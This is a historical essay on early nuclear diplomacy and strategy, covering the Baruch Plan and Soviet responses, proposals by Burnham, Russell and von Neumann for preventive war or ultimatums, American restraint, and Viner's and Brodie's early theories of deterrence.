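Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, kept the Authority and most of its functions, though it allowed for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and left open the arrangements for each kind of uranium deposit. Its main addition was punishment for violations.

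The consultants' plan would warn governments of a violation but left them to decide how to respond. Baruch's group had worried about this since the spring. After the group met Oppenheimer on 5 April, John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, wrote in a memorandum that he doubted Americans would attack with atomic bombs because a foreign country had broken the rules. He called this the crux of the issue.

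Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment, even of itself. Baruch proposed removing the veto in these cases. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for extended debate.

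Some American officials and foreign delegates thought this was a mistake. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson that it was unwise even to raise enforcement before the Commission had explored what an authority should do. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Punishing the Soviet Union for seizing a plant would mean war with a great power under any voting rule, and removing the veto would hardly change which governments were willing to fight. Baruch could reply that governments would find it harder to back down if they had agreed to penalties in advance, and Hancock feared that his own country would back down. But the Soviet government was certain to object, so the clause did considerable harm to the negotiation for a modest gain in enforcement.

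Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only after a control system was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had left the timing to negotiation, and Acheson's committee had written only that the United States would have to stop production at some stage.

### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order. Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986) print the text in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, a collection from a Moscow publisher. The parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators. Potyarkin and Kortunov call the American complaint that the draft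 lacked controls a "far-fetched pretext", but the draft's eight articles provide for no inspectors and leave each government to enforce the ban on itself.

On 24 July Gromyko rejected both the Authority and the loss of the veto, according to Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Plan*. A week later he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy* reports that he also said the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. Under the Charter, however, any permanent member could have vetoed those sanctions.

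The Soviet government then moved towards accepting inspection. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) traces the change through cables in Stalin's personal files. On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, urged his government to abandon its "passive defense" because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked Baruch's plan at the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. On 7 November Molotov reported to Stalin that the Americans were criticising Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and suggested adding inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the suggestion two days later.

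### The vote and the stalemate

Baruch wanted a decision before the end of the year. The UN Atomic Energy Commission included his proposals of 5 December in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), which records that the Soviet representative did not take part in discussing the draft.

The Commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). OSTI's *International Control* dates the vote to 31 December, but that was the day the chairman sent the report to the Security Council. Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system specifically under the Security Council, that its clause on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that prohibition of the weapons should have come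 first.

The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which did not adopt it and in March 1947 asked for a second report. On 11 June the Soviet delegation proposed an International Control Commission whose staff would periodically visit mines and plants, examine their records and check their stocks. This was a real change from the draft of the previous June. But nations would still have owned and run the plants, an arrangement Barnard and colleagues had rejected in 1946 because inspectors could not make it safe. The United States turned the proposal down.

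By June 1948 the Commission had produced three reports. The Security Council voted nine to none, with two abstentions, to send them to the General Assembly, but its *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) did not endorse them. Later that year the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and a control system take effect at the same time. In November, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet delegates received draft instructions to treat national quotas for atomic production, also under discussion, as useless without a ban.

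### Two orders of steps

The American and Soviet governments both proposed plans under which no country would ultimately have atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk.

| Order | Step | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| American | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over the mines | The Soviet Union, which loses the ore for a bomb of its own while America keeps its bombs |
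| American | The Authority takes over the American plants and builds others abroad | Mainly the Soviet Union, until the new plants are running; America gradually loses its lead |
| American | America disposes of its bombs | Both, to a seizure with perhaps a year's warning |
| Soviet | All parties destroy their bombs within three months | The United States, the only country that has any |
| Soviet | Each country passes its own laws against violations | Whichever side keeps its word |
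| Soviet | Governments agree on a system of control | The United States, which has already given up its main bargaining advantage |

Soviet officials had reason to doubt that the United States would ever take the last step. Acheson's committee had written that the United States would decide when to stop making bombs "under its constitutional processes", and the consultants had assured American readers that the country would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway. By then the Soviet Union would have let foreign geologists search its territory and given up its ore. Judging by the vote of December 1946, the Soviet Union would have had one ally among the other eleven members if an international majority had decided when each stage was complete.

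Officials in Washington saw a similar trap in the order of steps the Soviet Union proposed. The United States would have had to scrap its bombs relying only on a promise, while its forces were demobilising rapidly and Soviet troops remained in Europe. If the Soviet Union then built bombs in secret, nobody would have had the right to look for them.

Each danger was somewhat smaller than it seemed to the side facing it. The Soviet draft did not require anyone to close plants that made uranium or plutonium for explosives, so the United States could have kept its plants running and rebuilt its stock of bombs before anyone else had one. The Soviet Union was already exposed to American bombs, but the sequence of steps the United States proposed would have prolonged that exposure and prevented the Soviet Union from ending it by building its own bomb.

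An exchange in small steps would have been difficult too. As long as the Soviet Union had no bombs, the United States could keep its monopoly with only a few, so scrapping half of its bombs would not have offered much reassurance. And if the talks failed, American officers would still know where the Soviet mines were, and Soviet physicists would still know what the Americans had told them. The 1948 proposal for a simultaneous ban and control system looked fairer, but the two sides would still have had to decide who held bombs while control was being established. Barnard and colleagues expected that to take years, whereas a government can dismantle its bombs in months.

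### Explanations for the failure

The best-documented explanation is that Stalin meant to have a bomb regardless of the talks in New York. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so they needed a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan. The cables fit this reading, since the Soviet Union accepted inspection only after its adviser and its foreign minister had pointed out how bad its position looked. Gromyko, who was there, said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is strong testimony, though he gave it forty years later. The crash programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused a deal, because a government may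 start building a weapon and still be willing to trade it away.

American leaders were also reluctant to lose their advantage. In May 1946 Time reported that officials in Washington saw the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power politics. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Potyarkin and Kortunov go too far when they quote Baruch's memoirs, "Don't let us be the first to disarm!", and conclude that he never intended real disarmament. An American policy paper in the State Department's published records argued that the country should lead the way to control while it was still ahead, because its lead would shrink. American officials could sincerely offer to give up the monopoly at the end of the process and still refuse to risk it at the start. Soviet archives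 cannot show what Truman would have done, but Gromyko also recalled that Stalin expected Truman to keep his bombs.

Secrecy made both governments more cautious. Barnard and colleagues accepted that the Commission could not begin its work unless the United States released some secret information, and that a dishonest government could use it to speed up a bomb. For the Soviet Union, the greater danger was letting foreigners in. Potyarkin and Kortunov object that Baruch's agency would have let the United States collect military intelligence. The complaint was self-serving but correct, since a world survey of uranium would have helped American planners choose targets while only the United States had atomic bombs. The 1946 cables show that Stalin was prepared to accept inspection bodies under the Security Council, but not that he would have let a foreign authority own and run Soviet mines.

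Espionage probably mattered less. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. That year the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria also sent Stalin a report on an approach to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr; the report appears in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). Stolen information made the secrets that America was offering to share in stages less valuable to Stalin, so he had less to lose by refusing. But he still lacked enough uranium and the plants to process it, and Baruch's plan would have required him to hand over his uranium and stop building the plants.

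If Stalin would have refused any terms, reordering the plan's steps could not have saved it. The negotiations did not test whether he would have, because the United States never offered to give up its bombs before control was working, and the Soviet Union never offered to let an international authority take over its mines. Each government therefore had sound reasons to refuse the other's proposal even if it wanted an agreement.

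## World order by force during the American monopoly, 1945–1950

Some people who thought only a single authority could prevent atomic war concluded from the Soviet refusals that the United States would have to impose a world order itself while its monopoly lasted.

### Burnham's case for an American empire

James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, argued for world order by force in his book *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He predicted that one or two large wars in which both sides used atomic weapons would probably destroy civilization, and he thought that any serious policy had to produce results within a decade.

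Abolishing the bomb seemed impossible to him. Governments could sink their bombs in the sea and wreck the plants, but scientists and engineers would soon build more. To stop them, governments would have to abolish modern science and industry, which would destroy the civilization they were trying to save.

Burnham then imagined two powers with atomic weapons. The leader of Power A knows that Power B could quickly destroy his country. He cannot count on B's goodwill, especially since B's leaders know that he could destroy them. Some hothead in B's capital, or some wise statesman, may already be giving the order. A's leader therefore has to strike first and by surprise, and B's leaders reason the same way. Burnham compared this to "a grenade with the pin already pulled". He thought it foolish to expect fear of retaliation to keep the peace, because in most modern wars each side had believed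 it was forestalling the other.

Burnham argued that if only one power had atomic weapons, it would lose its strongest motive for using them, the fear that someone else would use them first. It could not claim self-defence if it used them, and at worst only the other side's territory would become an atomic wasteland. He thought a United Nations commission could not hold such a monopoly because its members would remain sovereign and would in practice divide control among themselves. Most countries lacked the uranium, the factories or the population, and Britain was in decline, so the only candidates were the United States and the Soviet Union.

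Burnham admired the idea of a world government by consent but thought nobody could create one in time. Like Niebuhr, he denied that the American colonies offered a precedent. The Greek city-states, he noted, shared a culture and faced conquest by Macedonia and then Rome, yet never united. The alternative was a "World Empire", his term for a state that dominated the world, arose at least partly through coercion, and gave one people more than an equal share of power. He imagined New York and Pennsylvania forcing the other colonies into a union by threats, bribes and some fighting, while keeping control of the army and foreign affairs. The empire's one essential task would be to preserve the atomic monopoly, and it could leave much else to its members. He expected its founders to call it a federation.

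He wanted the United States to begin by offering Britain and its Dominions common citizenship. It should then attract other countries with loans and trade, backed by economic sanctions and, as a last resort, atomic bombs. He did not call for an immediate attack on the Soviet Union. He hoped its people would overthrow the regime from within, and he thought a bold American policy would frighten its leaders into major concessions. But he wanted the United States to be ready for war at all times, and he feared a war soon less than one that began after the Soviet Union had atomic weapons.

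### What a first strike would have to achieve

The argument from mutual fear depends on the premise that a first strike would cripple the enemy's ability to hit back. Burnham gives this premise to his imaginary leader and does not defend it. The leader expects severe retaliation, but thinks that with luck his country can survive it, and that he will have crushed the enemy "at one massive blow".

Suppose A's leader counts the harm of suffering a surprise attack as 100. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will attack while he waits, the expected harm of waiting is 20. If B could do only 10 units of damage after a first strike by A, A does better to strike. If B could still do 90, A does better to wait until he is more than 90 per cent sure that B is about to attack. B's leaders can make the same calculation, so they too have less reason to strike, and each side has less reason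 to suspect the other. Schelling formally analysed this kind of mutual fear about a decade later.

Burnham's own forecast of the war also makes the leader's luck look unlikely, because he expected both sides to destroy a great many of each other's cities quickly. The two passages do not quite contradict each other, since he allowed that Western civilization might survive one atomic war and collapse only after the next. Still, a leader who expected to lose most of his cities would need strong evidence of an enemy attack before starting the war himself.

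Burnham could reply that frightened leaders miscalculate, and that one mistake would be enough. That is a good reason to think the rivalry dangerous, but it does not make war certain. The premise was also most plausible when a country had just built its first bombs. It would have few bombs and few aircraft to carry them, and a surprise attack might destroy most of them on the ground. The temptation to strike first would shrink if the country later built more bombers and scattered them.

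### What Russell proposed

Bertrand Russell wanted a world government too, and for several years he was willing to threaten war to get it. In *Russell's Leviathan*, Lippincott compares Russell's reasoning to that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people can escape constant violence only by submitting to an overwhelming power. Russell had argued since 1916 that an international authority would need enough force to defeat any nation or group of nations. He expected that a single dominant country would probably have to found this authority.

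People have disagreed ever since about whether he advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions:

1. The West should attack the Soviet Union now or soon (outright advocacy).
2. The West should attack unless Moscow accepts international control under threat of war, and Moscow will probably accept (a threat expecting assent).
3. The West should attack unless Moscow accepts, and Moscow will probably refuse (a threat expecting refusal).

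Perkins finds that Russell never took the first position, took the second in public from 1945 to 1947, and took the third once, in a private letter.

| Date | Where | What Russell wrote or said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Letter to his friend Gamel Brenan | Only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it |
| 20 October 1945 | *Cavalcade*, a British magazine | Russia should have time to join a confederation; if it refused, war would be justified |
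| 28 November 1945 | House of Lords | Russia would see the case for international control if someone put it convincingly |
| Late 1947 | Speech on international government | If the rest of the world insisted to the point of war, Russia would very probably give way |
| 3 December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | An alliance should tell Russia to join or face war; he was inclined to think it would join |
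| 6 March 1948 | *The New Leader*, an American magazine | The West should make the threat; he had no opinion on whether Russia would comply |
| 5 May 1948 | Letter to Walter Marseille | War would be worth its cost, and he did not think Russia would yield without it |
| 20 November 1948 | Westminster School, London | The West should arm so heavily that Russia would see it could not win |
| 3 September 1949 | *The New Leader* | The West should insist on control, even to the point of war, while it still could |

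Russell's letter to Brenan, the wife of the writer Gerald Brenan, shows that he had considered outright war within a month of Hiroshima. He recognised what it might achieve but refused to recommend it. He came closer to recommending it in the *Cavalcade* article, where he wrote that if Russia refused, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find" (quoted in Blitz, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*). But he also called his plan utopian, because it would require the United States to give up sovereignty too. As a lesser alternative, he suggested that America keep its monopoly and protect any country that agreed not to make atomic bombs.

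In the two speeches of late 1947, Russell was confident that the threat would work. If it did not, he thought a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs. In private he was less hopeful. He wrote to Einstein on 24 November 1947 that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia (quoted in Hayhurst (1991), *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death*). Nine days later he told the Royal Empire Society that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce. Perkins mentions the letter as an early sign of doubt, but it matters more than that, because Perkins excuses the public statements largely on the ground that Russell expected Moscow to agree.

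Russell's letter to Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, is hard to excuse. Russell expected a Soviet invasion to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries". He wrote that war would be worthwhile even then, and that "Communism must be wiped out". His only qualifications were that he hoped he was wrong about the Russians, and that it would be an immense gain if the West could wait and still defend its lines in Germany and Italy. Blitz attributes the letter's tone to the Berlin blockade, but the full blockade began in June, after Russell wrote the letter. Soviet authorities had, however, been interfering with traffic to the city since the end of March.

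The talk at Westminster School caused the most trouble. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, Russell replied that if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy, there were three possibilities: war before it had atomic bombs, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported a call for atomic war. Nigel Lawson, then a pupil at the school and later Britain's finance minister, remembered the talk that way fifty years later. Yet Russell had already told the same audience that the only course was to strengthen the Western alliance and hope Soviet leaders would see that they could not win. The three outcomes he ranked in his answer were all bad, and Blitz argues that his listeners forgot the outcome he preferred, a settlement without war.

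The last statement in the table appeared five days after the first Soviet atomic test, before anyone in the West knew of it.

### Russell's denials

Russell wrote to the *Observer* within days of the Westminster talk to deny that he had urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In October 1954 Marseille published the 1948 letter. When John Freeman asked him in a 1959 television interview whether he had advocated preventive war against Russia, Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He soon explained that he had completely forgotten his earlier view when he made the denials. By 1962 he was again calling the claim that he had advocated war a fiction.

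Perkins thinks the denials up to 1953 were essentially accurate if Russell meant that he had never urged war outright. He does not believe that Russell had forgotten his policy of threats, since Russell had described it in print only two years before the 1953 denial. Perkins speculates that Russell did forget the Marseille letter and wanted to draw attention away from its worst sentence. By then Russell was campaigning against nuclear weapons. In his later accounts, Russell described the letter as if he had expected Moscow to give way, but the letter contradicts this.

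Blitz thinks Russell accepted his critics' wording out of exasperation, after years of giving the same explanation, and not because he had been hiding anything. Blitz also rejects the label of preventive war, because Russell proposed threatening war to prevent it. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, rather than to a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. In Blitz's view, whether the threat was justified did not depend on how likely Moscow was to comply.

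Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, replied that Blitz had made the proposal sound too mild, because Russell wanted the West to go to war if Moscow refused, not merely threaten to. Perkins also argued that someone who makes a threat believing the other side will refuse is close to advocating war outright.

Perkins is right on the first point, since Russell told Freeman that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Perkins's second point helps in judging Russell's character, but a government deciding whether to issue an ultimatum would need to know its chance of success, and Russell's confidence was little evidence of that. Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both scholars conclude that Russell never publicly called for an immediate attack, and that for several years he recommended an ultimatum that could have led to one.

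### Von Neumann and the officers

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had helped design the plutonium bomb, apparently wanted war without an ultimatum. The usual evidence is a remark that Blitz traces, through two later books, to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's (1957) obituary in Life magazine. Blair quotes von Neumann as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The exact words are uncertain because Blair does not say who heard them or where, and von Neumann was no longer alive to confirm or correct them.

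According to Blair, the remark reflected von Neumann's belief that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable. Von Neumann did not think it could come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. This view is close to Burnham's, and Blair does not attribute it to game theory. If the date is right, von Neumann was also recommending war against the Soviet Union after it had tested a bomb and ended the American monopoly.

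Some American officers held similar views. Groves wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country, other than a firm ally, that began to build bombs. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester counts Groves and the air force generals Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad among the advocates of preventive war. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, which reviews the book, reports Quester's finding that few people argued for preventive war in public.

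Two American officials publicly supported preventive war in the summer of 1950, after war had broken out in Korea. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him. Truman told the nation on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

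Perkins contends that the Defense Department went further than Russell, because between 1946 and 1950 it drew up secret plans, including Broiler and Trojan, for surprise atomic attacks on the Soviet Union. But military staffs also plan for wars they do not intend to start, so the plans are better evidence of how officers meant to fight a war than that they wanted to start one.

### Why Washington declined

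The United States had far fewer bombs than most people imagined. The government later declassified the yearly totals.

| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile | Proposals for the use of force |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Russell's first ultimatum |
| 1946 | 9 | Groves's remark on hostile atomic plants |
| 1947 | 13 | Burnham's book; Russell's two speeches |
| 1948 | 50 | Russell's letter to Marseille |
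| 1949 | 170 | Russell's last call for an ultimatum |
| 1950 | 299 | Von Neumann's reported remark; the Matthews speech |

If each of the 13 bombs the United States had in 1947 had burned out as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb, they would have destroyed about 57 square miles, or three and a half times the area lost in the great Tokyo fire raid. The bombs were stored in parts that a trained team needed about two days to assemble, and at the end of 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. Because the totals were secret, neither Burnham nor Russell could have known how limited an arsenal backed the threats they recommended.

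A larger stockpile would not necessarily have brought a quick victory either. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the government surrender. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which about ten times as many of its people had died.

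The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought that if war came in 1950, Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia, and could also bomb Britain. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (*United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*), an April 1950 policy paper drafted by State and Defense Department officials, reported this estimate. *NSC 68* also held that American atomic weapons could strike a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war. Until then, the United States and its allies could do little more than delay the Soviet advance. A war to save the West might therefore have begun with the loss of most of Western Europe. Russell had accepted that outcome in his letter to Marseille, but the European governments whose countries would have been overrun had no reason to.

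The drafters considered four courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Americas, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the non-communist countries. They chose the last. They called an unprovoked attack "generally unacceptable to Americans" and thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". They expected many people to doubt that the war was just, particularly in Western Europe, where a Soviet occupation would have killed the most articulate opponents of communism. They also thought the victors would struggle to create a satisfactory international order and would be little closer to winning the contest of ideas. In a passage that Lumen Learning reprints, they described force as "a last resort for a free society".

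They also ruled out Russell's milder proposal, writing that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. But they accepted much of the case for urgency. They expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union could launch a devastating surprise atomic attack, and they meant the build-up to deter it.

Quester concludes that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The United States had been willing to kill civilians on a huge scale in Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so its reluctance must have been more about starting a war than about bombing cities. Before 1949, practical reasons alone could explain American restraint. By 1950 the United States had some 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, so the military case for striking was stronger than in 1947, and moral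 and political objections probably mattered more. But the danger to Western Europe remained, so the record does not show that morality alone would have been enough to prevent a strike.

### What the conclusion depends on

Burnham, Russell and von Neumann all compared a war now with a worse war later. Putting rough numbers on the comparison can test their conclusion. Suppose the later war, with atomic bombs on both sides, would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that this war happens. The expected harm from an ultimatum is the harm of a war now multiplied by the chance that Moscow refuses, assuming that the West carries out its threat. The figures below are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

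| Outlook | Chance of a later war | Cost of war now | Chance the threat succeeds | Average cost of an ultimatum | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Russell's speeches of 1947 | 80% | 20 | 75% | 5 | 80 |
| Close to his letter to Marseille | 80% | 50 | 10% | 45 | 80 |
| The same, but a later war is unlikely | 20% | 50 | 10% | 45 | 20 |
| A later war is unlikely, but the threat usually works | 20% | 50 | 75% | 12.5 | 20 |

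Anyone who assumes an 80 per cent chance of a later war will favour an ultimatum under either of Russell's outlooks, even when Moscow is likely to refuse. On these numbers, even attacking without an ultimatum is better than waiting, with a loss of 20 in the first row and 50 in the second. If the later war is unlikely, an ultimatum makes sense only if the threat usually works.

The table makes the ultimatum look better than it should because it leaves out the chance that success would not last. A defeated or humiliated Russia might build bombs in secret, or another country might build them. Quester judged that a preventive war would have fallen far short of a permanent solution. If a 10 per cent chance of a later atomic war remained after the ultimatum succeeded, the ultimatum's average cost would rise by 10. In the last row the total would rise to 22.5, and waiting would be better.

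Burnham thought a later war was almost certain, but his conclusion depended on assuming that a first strike would cripple retaliation and that the Soviet Union was bound to seek world conquest soon. Blitz quotes an anonymous 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article in which the American diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet leaders felt no need to rush because they believed history would bring them victory anyway. If Kennan was right, the United States had time to see whether the danger would pass.

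An immediate war would also have been worse than its advocates supposed, given the small atomic stockpile and the Red Army's position. They tended to count Western losses and pay less attention to the Soviet civilians atomic bombs would kill. Those deaths would have been close to certain, whereas the later war the advocates hoped to prevent was only a forecast, so anyone who gave Soviet lives equal weight needed much stronger evidence that war was coming.

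The chance that a threat would succeed is the hardest of the three to estimate, because Washington never issued the ultimatum. Kennan warned that threats could make yielding too damaging for the Soviet government, even if it recognized that yielding was sensible. Stalin also blockaded West Berlin while only the United States had atomic bombs, so the monopoly alone did not make him cautious. An ultimatum would have given Moscow a chance to agree, but it would also have sacrificed surprise, giving the Red Army time to move west before the first bomb fell.

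## Deterrence before it had a theory, 1945–1957

When American officials decided in 1950 to arm against a Soviet surprise attack rather than forestall it, they relied on deterrence, an idea almost as old as the bomb. In September 1945 the University of Chicago invited forty-six scientists, economists and officials to a conference on controlling atomic energy. Jacob Viner, an economist at the university, wrote in a memorandum for it that "retaliation in equal terms is unavoidable", and that this made the bomb a deterrent to war. The historian Theodore Draper quotes the memorandum in The New York Review of Books and credits Viner with being the first to use the word "deterrent" about the bomb. Franck and colleagues had considered and rejected the same idea in June.

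Viner went further in a November talk, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, which appeared in January 1946 in the same journal issue as Oppenheimer's *Atomic Weapons*. He disputed what nearly everyone believed, that the bomb gave a great advantage to the side that struck first. He thought no country with atomic bombs would be foolish enough to keep them all in a few places. A country that scattered them could lose its cities and still destroy the attacker's within hours. He could not see what difference it would make if one country lost its cities at nine in the morning and the other at noon.

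Viner saw little prospect of world government while two states dominated the world and neither would give up its vital interests for such a government. He hoped instead for conscientious diplomacy among the great powers, with support from the United Nations.

### Brodie's answer to Oppenheimer

Bernard Brodie, a former student of Viner's, also spoke at the Chicago conference. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he answered Oppenheimer's claim that the bomb was "a weapon for aggressors" and that surprise and terror were as intrinsic to it as the atomic nuclei.

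Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. Japan had been unable to retaliate in kind. An attacker would gain little by destroying the cities of a country that could, because he would lose his own a few hours or days later. He might evacuate his people as his bombers reached their targets, but he could not evacuate his factories. Even if he won, he would suffer far more destruction than any defeated country in history, and Brodie thought no victory was worth that.

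Brodie also thought that a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an aggressor, or even the aggressor's belief in one. Suppose an aggressor values the destruction of his rival at 10 and counts the loss of his own cities as 100. On average he gains only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 per cent. If bigger bombs raise his loss to 1,000, a chance of just over 1 per cent will deter him. Brodie made the same point without numbers, writing that even a marginal chance of retaliation would deter more as the results became more horrible.

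This calculation assumes that a government will be left in peace if it does not attack. But its leaders may fear, like the leader of Burnham's Power A, that their rival will attack anyway. If they put that risk at 30 per cent, the chance of retaliation needed to deter them rises from 10 to 40 per cent on the first set of figures. Deterring frightened leaders therefore takes a much surer threat than deterring greedy ones. Brodie recognised this fear, but mainly in a war already under way, when each side would dread that the other might use the bomb at any moment.

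Until then, he wrote, armed forces had existed to win wars, but "from now on" their "chief purpose must be to avert them". He thought the most urgent task was to ensure that the United States could still hit back after losing its cities. He wanted a separate retaliatory force, spread over many remote reservations, with its own communications and with its weapons hidden and, where possible, underground. He added that ships carrying atomic bombs would give an aggressor another reason to hesitate, because nobody can plot a fleet at sea on a map.

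He had no patience with plans to break up the great cities, which some advocates expected to cost $300 billion. If planners turned a city three miles square into a strip nine miles long and one mile wide, an enemy would need three bombs instead of one to destroy it, and two extra bombs were far cheaper than a new city.

### Feasibility and world government

Brodie complained that advocates of world government argued on an "or else" basis that left no room to ask whether it was achievable. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, reprints a passage about people who assumed that modern man must be "obsolete or fully ripe for the millennium", which appears to be aimed at Norman Cousins's editorial. Brodie thought people had always resisted dramatic changes in behaviour, especially changes for the better, so he wanted to examine the other possibilities first.

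His chapter belonged to a book by five Yale scholars, and the others made the objection more specific. Homrig (1988), in *Book Analysis*, reports that Percy Corbett considered a world government the soundest way to peace but almost impossible to achieve. Frederick Dunn's introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) argued that states would have to accept control voluntarily, because no higher power could impose it, but that the more of them kept their word, the more a single cheat would gain. Dunn ended with the paradox that the best way to avoid atomic war was to get rid of war altogether, yet the strongest help in getting rid of war was, for the present, the ability to wage atomic war at a moment's notice.

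None of this ruled out international control. In 1946 Brodie thought it too early to predict that control would fail, because the Acheson–Lilienthal plan had been well received. But he wanted almost perfectly effective safeguards, since a state that secretly kept bombs after the others had given them up would have a monopoly, and he could imagine few situations worse for peace. Part of the appeal of deterrence was that the United States could pursue it, for instance by scattering its bombers, without the agreement of the Soviet Union or any other state.

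Brodie made the comparison look more one-sided than it was. World government needed Soviet consent, which was not on offer, but deterrence needed the leaders of every nuclear state to hold back in every crisis for as long as they had the weapons. He conceded that irresponsible or desperate men might again rule powerful states, and hoped at least to persuade their generals that aggression would bring heavy losses. This was a good reason to expect peace in the next few years. He had much less to offer on the long run, which was what the federalists were asking about, and he partly admitted this when he wrote that a purely military solution would not be adequate.

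### What the case left open

The further condition for deterrence that Brodie saw most clearly was that the retaliatory force had to survive. He doubted that an aggressor could count on destroying all of it in one blow. Allied aircraft had dropped thousands of tons of bombs on the launching sites of Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles during the war, and he thought this showed that only occupying such sites would finally stop their use, though he admitted that atomic bombs might work better. He did not calculate how many airfields, aircraft or hours of warning the United States would need. Viner assumed that governments would take the obvious precautions, but in the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND found that the American air force had not taken them.

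Brodie did not ask why a president would order retaliation once deterrence had failed. By then American cities would be gone, and killing millions of Soviet civilians would not bring them back. He may have missed this problem because he still thought of retaliation as part of a longer war, with invasions, occupation and an eventual surrender. In such a war, destroying the enemy's industry has a military purpose. If both countries could be in ruins within a day, that purpose largely disappears, and an aggressor might bet that a sensible opponent would not retaliate. Arnold Wolfers came closer to the problem in his chapter of the same book. According to Homrig, he warned that nothing could threaten deterrence more than the impression that Americans "could not take it". Thomas Schelling's work on how to make such threats believable came more than a decade later.

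Both Brodie and Dunn worried about allies. Brodie wrote that weak states would still need protection, and that only a great power that had made itself less vulnerable could provide it. But he feared that the bomb would help a new Hitler take small countries one after another by blackmail, because the great powers would be too afraid of war to resist. Dunn thought it unreasonable to expect a nation with no stake in a war to "risk its very life merely to fulfill a promise" to an ally. Viner had suggested that small countries could protect themselves by building their own bombs, but Brodie doubted that a small country would dare to threaten a great neighbour that was sure to overrun it.

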